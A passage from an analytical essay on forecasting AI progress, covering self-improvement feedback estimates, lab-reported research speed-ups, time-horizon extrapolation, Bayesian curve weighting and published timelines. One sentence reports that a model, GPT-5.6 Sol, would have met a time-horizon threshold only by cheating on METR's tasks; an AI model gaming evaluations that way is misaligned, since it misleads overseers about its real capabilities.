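The third number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

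For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded, so the paper concludes that the loop was not sustaining itself over this period.

The conclusion depends on both sides of the comparison. The fourfold figure is self-reported and, according to the paper, very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point. If the fourfold gain is real but applies only to labour, and labour is a third of research input, the result is 3% per point.

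Other choices favour acceleration. Anson Ho estimates that algorithmic efficiency across all of model development improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If so, and if research input still triples, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. The average over 16 points may also hide a rising trend. If the entire fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17%, above even the original threshold. However, OpenAI's rapid increase in inference for research suggests that research input is now growing faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold.

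Naam is more sceptical in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. He calculates from the available data that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The paper's main estimate implies that it would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger, but METR's survey figures would raise that to 3.6 to 7.3 times. Much of the gap between Naam's estimate and the paper's could therefore come from how far one trusts researchers' reports of their own productivity. Naam still expects very fast progress, and he says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

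Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration a very loose first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Measurements from inside the laboratories

The laboratories have the best data on AI's contribution to research, but they choose what to publish. The table shows who produced each figure.

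| Measure | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which Claude beat researchers | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Anthropic staff's productivity with AI | About 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview, about 12 times with an internal model in October 2026 | Self-reported by staff |
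| Daily spending on coding agents by the median OpenAI researcher | Near zero in February 2026, about $600 in late August | Self-reported by OpenAI |
| Overall speed-up of research at Anthropic, August 2026 | "Not yet by a factor of 2" | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Pace of capability improvement at Anthropic, October 2026 | About 2 times the earlier rate, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | METR, from Anthropic's data |

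The first two rows come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, via Cunningham and colleagues. The OpenAI spending figures come from a chart that Willison (2026) describes. These figures show that researchers find the agents worth using, but spending is an input, so a twelvefold rise in it doesn't imply any particular rise in discoveries.

Staff surveys are the weakest evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research has also found that people answer such questions poorly. The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on Slack, and METR gave it very little weight. Even if the figure were true, total research effort would rise only about 2.3-fold, assuming labour is a third of the input.

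Anthropic stated publicly that its speed-up had not reached a factor of two, but its private analysis was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report put the central estimate just below two. The private version described this estimate as more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

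The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's later estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. According to Infobae, the estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025, part of which serves as the baseline, may have been unusually slow.

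Estimates of the speed-up have risen over time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls a figure of at least 1.5 in one Anthropic model report in September and about 1.7 in a later one, before METR's 1.9. METR got its higher figure by adding unreleased models to the data, so the three figures don't track a rising speed-up. They do suggest that outsiders who see only public models will notice an acceleration late.

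Growth accounting offers a check on the twofold figure. If capability improves twice as fast while computing grows at its old rate, algorithms must account for all of the additional progress. With the growth rates of Genewein and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 34-fold a year instead of threefold. That is possible, but it is a much larger change than "twice as fast" suggests. The size of the change is also a reason to suspect that some of the gain is specific to the kinds of tasks in the index.

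Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had also raised the possibility that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump from an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's finding on compute is evidence against this, but outsiders can't check that finding because of Anthropic's redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

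A forecast of transformative AI also depends on which capabilities improve. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects the rapid gains in mathematics and other fields with checkable answers to reach AI research, and progress in every other field to follow soon afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues separate these two steps. The loop of AI improving AI requires only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, while effects on the economy require broad ones. AI could therefore keep getting better at optimizing its own training while improving much more slowly at work where success is hard to check.

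### One parameter in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures model uses the trend in time horizons to forecast when AI will automate coding and then surpass people generally. One of its parameters, here called d, sets how hard each doubling of the time horizon is compared with the one before. Doublings get easier if d is below 1, stay equally hard if it is 1, and get harder if it is above 1.

With the default settings of one version, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast date of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to match a faster scenario, changing d from 0.85 to 1 moves the date from December 2027 to November 2034. A researcher at METR notes that the same parameter can move the forecast date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on its value.

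As a simplified illustration of why d matters so much, suppose that the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before. Fifteen doublings would raise a time horizon of 16 hours to about 260 years of full-time work.

| d | Time for 15 doublings | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 24 months | 27 months |
| 0.92 | 36 months | 50 months |
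| 0.99 | 56 months | 33 years |
| 1 | 60 months | Never |
| 1.08 | 109 months | Never |

The argument for a value below 1 is that a system able to do any human task would have an infinite time horizon, so if such a system is possible, doublings must get easier at some point.

The objection is that long tasks are harder and also have more steps, and a system can make a mistake at any step. A system with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. Cutting the risk to 0.1% extends that to 693 steps. Each doubling of the time horizon requires halving the error rate, and the horizon is infinite only if the error rate is zero. On this view, greater intelligence helps with difficult steps, but occasional errors keep the horizon finite, and a d of 1 is a reasonable default.

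Better error correction could weaken the objection, since a mistake the system notices and repairs isn't fatal. It is unclear whether difficulty or occasional errors limit today's models more, because METR's longer tasks are also harder. But even if the argument for an infinite horizon is right, it doesn't imply a d of 0.92. A d of 0.99 also leads to an infinite horizon, yet it gives almost the same forecast as exponential growth for the next 15 doublings.

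It will take a long time to settle the question with time-horizon data. After 17 months, a series with a d of 0.92 would be only 1.7 times as high as one with a d of 1, which is within METR's usual margin of error for a single model. The feedback equation doesn't help much either, because nobody has measured λ or β precisely enough. If the time horizon rose in proportion to A, a d of 0.92 would correspond to λ exceeding β by only 0.12.

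## Combining the methods into a forecast

Curve fitting, hindcasts and causal models usually leave a forecaster with several curves that could each be right. To get one probability out of them, the forecaster can weight the curves and average what they predict:

1. Define an event that other people can check, with a deadline.
2. Choose the series that will decide it.
3. State a baseline, usually the recent growth rate continued.
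4. List the rival curves.
5. Give each curve a weight, so that the weights add up to 100%.
6. Multiply each curve's chance of the event by its weight and add the results.
7. Write down, before new data arrive, which readings would change the weights and by how much.

The example below is written from the viewpoint of a forecaster in spring 2026, when METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview to be at least 16 hours.

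### One work month by the end of 2027

The event to forecast is METR publishing a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours for a model released by 31 December 2027. This threshold is one work month, or a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. A calendar month is 730 hours, which is 2.1 doublings longer and would take more than eight additional months to reach even if the horizon doubled every four months. A forecast of "a month" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies a work month or a calendar month.

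Cheating counts as failure under this definition. If it counted as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would have settled the question by mid-2026. The event also depends on METR having tasks long enough to measure such a horizon, which it lacked in spring 2026.

Going from 16 to 167 hours takes log₂(167/16) = 3.38 doublings. The table compares a baseline of one doubling every four months with three alternatives, measuring time from 1 April 2026. In the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The S-curve has an early doubling time of four months and a ceiling of 100 hours.

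| Curve | Reaches 167 hours | Horizon in April 2027 | Horizon in April 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | May 2027 | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | March 2028 | 53 hours | 172 hours |
| Accelerating | April 2027 | 167 hours | 6,600 hours |
| S-curve | Never | 60 hours | 92 hours |

Suppose the forecaster gives 40% weight to four-month doublings, 20% to seven-month doublings, 25% to the accelerating curve and 15% to the S-curve. Constant rates get most of the weight because they did best in Epoch AI's hindcasts, and the accelerating curve gets a quarter because several curves that bend upwards did almost as well. The S-curve's 15% covers only ceilings below the threshold. An S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 hours would look like four-month doublings until well after the deadline, so its weight is included in the 40% for that scenario.

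If every curve were exact, the two that cross before the deadline would give a probability of 65%. But the seven-month curve misses the deadline by less than three months, too little to treat as a certain no. We can instead assume that predictions for the end of 2027 are typically off by a factor of two, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Curve | Weight | Predicted horizon, end of 2027 | Chance of the event |
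|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 40% | 609 hours | 97% |
| Doubling every 7 months | 20% | 128 hours | 35% |
| Accelerating | 25% | 2,140 hours | Nearly 100% |
| S-curve | 15% | 88 hours | 18% |

The weighted probability is 73%. The S-curve contributes a little to this because a published estimate can be too high and cross the threshold even if the true horizon never does. Moving ten percentage points of weight from four-month doublings to the S-curve would lower the probability by eight points.

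The starting value is a lower bound, so all these dates are too late if the true horizon was higher. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 32 hours, the seven-month curve crosses in August 2027 instead of March 2028, and the probability rises to 83%.

### Updating on a reading a year later

Suppose that in April 2027 METR reports 120 hours for the best model. Bayes' rule says to multiply each curve's weight by how likely that reading would be if the curve were right, and then rescale the weights to add up to 100%. With bell-curve errors, the likelihood is proportional to

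e^(−d²/2σ²),

where d is the distance between the reading and the prediction in doublings, and σ is the typical error, also in doublings.

The update depends heavily on the size of σ. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the intervals in METR's data file as of October 2026. For GPT-5.2, the estimate is 5.9 hours, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 13.6 hours, roughly a factor of two either way. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top of the interval is five times the estimate. The table shows the update for each amount of error.

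| Curve | Predicted | Weight before | After, 95% interval of a factor of 2 | After, 95% interval of a factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 128 hours | 40% | 67% | 47% |
| Doubling every 7 months | 53 hours | 20% | 2% | 14% |
| Accelerating | 167 hours | 25% | 27% | 27% |
| S-curve | 60 hours | 15% | 4% | 12% |

With the smaller error, the reading is 15 times as likely under four-month doublings as under seven-month doublings, but with the larger error it is only 1.7 times as likely. If the chance of the event under each curve stays the same as in the earlier table, the overall probability rises from 73% to 93% with the smaller error and to 79% with the larger.

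The weight on acceleration hardly changes in either case. After one year, the accelerating curve is only 30% above the curve that doubles every four months, and the S-curve is only 15% above the one that doubles every seven months. The reading can therefore separate fast growth from slow growth, but it can't show whether growth is speeding up or levelling off. A second year helps much more, because the accelerating curve grows about 10-fold in the first year and 40-fold in the second, while the S-curve grows 3.8-fold and then 1.5-fold. Both steady curves grow by the same factor each year.

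Comparing one year's growth with the next on the same tasks also cancels consistent errors in human task times. The update above doesn't cancel these errors, and errors of the size that ErnestScribbler considered would shift the crossing date by almost five months at four-month doublings. It doesn't cancel uncertainty about the starting value either. Seven-month doublings from 32 hours would give 105 hours in April 2027, which fits the reading about as well as four-month doublings from 16 hours.

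Bayes' rule also can't add a curve that the forecaster left out. If the reading were 5,000 hours, all four curves would fit badly, yet the rule would give nearly all the weight to the least bad one. A forecaster should decide in advance how large a miss would call for a new list of curves.

### The rule that a trend lasts about as long again

In the example, curves whose growth rate changes have a 40% probability. Lindy's law, the default that Scott Alexander proposes in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, is one way to check such a figure.

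The rule follows from one assumption. Let the trend last L years in total, of which T have passed. If we are looking at it at a random moment in its life, the elapsed share T/L is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next s years if L is less than T + s, which means that T/L is greater than T/(T + s). The chance of that is

1 − T/(T + s) = s/(T + s).

With T = 7 and s = 2, this gives Alexander's 22% for a trend that began in 2019.

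This formula is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. Its median remaining life is seven years, but its average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", which is inconsistent with the 22%. A Pareto distribution with an average remaining life of seven years has an exponent of 2 and gives 1 − (7/9)² = 40%.

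The table shows the chance that the trend will change within two years for three start dates. 2017 is Alexander's other possible start for the trend, and 2024 is when growth in time horizons sped up. In the last column, the risk is the same every year and the median remaining life equals the trend's age.

| Start of trend | Pareto, exponent 1 | Pareto, exponent 2 | Constant yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
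| 2017 | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| 2019 | 22% | 40% | 18% |
| 2024 | 50% | 75% | 50% |

The answers range from 14% to 75% and depend more on the start date than on the distribution. For the 21 months in the worked example, the original formula gives 20% with a 2019 start and 47% with a 2024 start, so 40% is defensible. The rule doesn't help divide that 40% between acceleration and flattening.

The rule's main assumption, that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life, is also doubtful, because people tend to study a trend once it has become striking. The rule also ignores the causes of AI progress, which are partly known. If the trend started in 2019, the rule gives it a one-in-three chance of lasting until 2040, although growth in AI spending will almost certainly slow by the early 2030s. Alexander agrees that it is better to understand the process behind a trend, and offers the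 rule only for people who treat that process as a black box.

### Current forecasts and what they are forecasts of

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, publishes forecasts built much like the worked example. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Each forecaster weighted three methods, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

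They prefer the speed-up method, which assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The speed-up minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The starting value is hard to estimate. METR's study of programmers found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would delay the date by a year, to about May 2029. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group finds somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the inputs to each method.

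Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's November report on Anthropic. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of that happening in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

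Larger groups of forecasters give later dates. One question on the prediction site Metaculus covers "weakly general" AI, meaning a single system that can pass a Turing-style conversation test, do well on language and maths tests, and learn an old video game. A harder question also requires the system to assemble a model car by controlling a robot. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and people with strong forecasting records. The survey covered AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

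| Forecast | Event | Condition | Median or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated coder | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Same | 35–65% before 2028 |
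| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI above the 90th percentile in non-physical occupations | Arrives before 2100 (80% likely) | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

Some of the spread comes from the conditions the forecasts assume. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of arrival this century, and a median of 2050 conditional on that arrival, then the chance of arrival by 2050 is roughly 40% and the unconditional median is later than 2050. The AI Futures dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down, so anyone who expects regulation or a pause would need later dates.

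Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. AI that beats top experts at virtually every task would also meet the institute's definition, yet the AI Futures authors give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the typical expert on the panel expects to wait decades. The panel answered in spring, before METR's report, but one report is unlikely to explain a 20-year gap. A single median also leaves out a lot of uncertainty. Lifland's 10th percentile for an automated coder is June 2027 and his 90th is October 2070.

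### How earlier forecasts scored

Most of these dates are still in the future, so only shorter-term forecasts have been scored. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported having seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2.3 hours on the tasks METR used then, so that scenario was 3.5 times too high. Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Six months later, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours on METR's newer tasks.

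Extending a steady trend can also produce a forecast that is too low. Ho and colleagues extended a straight line through capability scores from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's scores, because reasoning models arrived just after that date. They forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They don't say whether these are working weeks, and nobody can score the forecast until that is settled.

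At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. A forecaster who uses evidence well should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, because a forecaster who could predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it. Repeated moves in one direction are therefore weak evidence of updating too slowly. Zvi also criticizes people who changed their forecasts only after METR's report for updating too slowly.

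The April revision also combined two changes. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in response to the trend. He also cut the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four-month doublings, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months. Recording such changes separately makes it easier to tell later which judgement was wrong.

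The clearest miss is a forecast from August, when the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies a factor of about 1.7, but the estimate has a wide range, so the miss isn't certain. In response, the AI Futures group kept only the simulated futures that matched the estimate, which moved the median date for a superhuman AI researcher to February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the date later again. Matching a noisy estimate too closely moves the forecast further than the evidence warrants, as the smaller error did in the Bayesian example.

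The score can also depend on the measure. In August, the group judged that progress was 70–90% as fast as in its AI 2027 scenario. In November, it put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of that scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overstates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. All three assessments could be right because they are based on different data series.

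By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### From a time horizon to transformative AI

A system with a 167-hour time horizon would complete half of the self-contained, automatically scored tasks that take a person a month, but transformative AI requires effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

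Even inside AI companies, performance varies widely between kinds of work. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them and 25% that involved code for running finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same figures, adds that agents succeeded on 29% of tasks to create environments for training and testing models. It also says OpenAI's specialists still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though some who work on the initial stage of training developed solutions jointly with AI.

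A forecaster can make the missing steps explicit by giving each its own probability. Suppose there is a 73% chance of a one-month time horizon by the end of 2027, a 30% chance that systems at that level can then do most computer-based jobs within two years, and a 30% chance that this transforms the economy within five more. The chance of all three by the end of 2034 is about 7%. A forecaster who goes straight from the 73% to a date for transformative AI is in effect setting both later probabilities to 100%. The two 30% figures are invented, and transformative AI could also arrive even if a step is missed.

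### Indicators to watch

A single alarm from a test for acceleration is a poor reason to change the weights. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test a method for detecting a doubling in the pace of AI progress. It usually detected a doubling within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the series without acceleration. If the method catches 90% of doublings, an alarm should raise a forecaster's probability of acceleration from 25% to only 44%. On real data, the method found a trend break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the doubling it was designed to detect.

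The number of developers in the data matters as well. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with competitors. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. If the two versions are comparable, OpenAI's rate is only about 1.2 times as fast. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, that part of the acceleration would fade once growth in those inputs stops speeding up.

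Success rates can't exceed 100%, so a forecast should extrapolate the odds of success instead. On OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks, those odds rose 3.6-fold in the seven months to October. Another 3.6-fold rise would take the success rate from 35% in October to 66% in May 2027. This trend is hard to interpret, however, because researchers may hand over harder or easier tasks as the agents improve.

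The cut-offs in the table are judgements, and a forecaster should replace them with their own before the next readings come in.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Favours acceleration | Favours steady growth | Favours flattening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in METR's time horizon, on the same tasks | About 8-fold at four-month doublings | Clearly faster than the year before | About the same as the year before | Clearly slower, with many long tasks still unsolved |
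| ECI, all developers | 14 points a year | Over 20 for a full year | 12 to 17 | Under 10 for a full year |
| Anthropic's internal index | 1.9 times its earlier pace | Pace keeps rising and other developers follow | Settles at a new constant pace | Falls below its earlier pace |
| OpenAI agents' success on 4–8 hour research tasks | 35% in October 2026 | Over 80% by May 2027 | About 66% by May 2027 | Under 45% by May 2027 |
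| AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff find useful | None | Many within a year | A gradual rise | Still none, while coding scores also slow |
| Spending on AI hardware | Growing about 2.5-fold a year | Growth continues while algorithms improve faster | Growth continues at a similar rate | Growth stops and algorithms don't make up for it |
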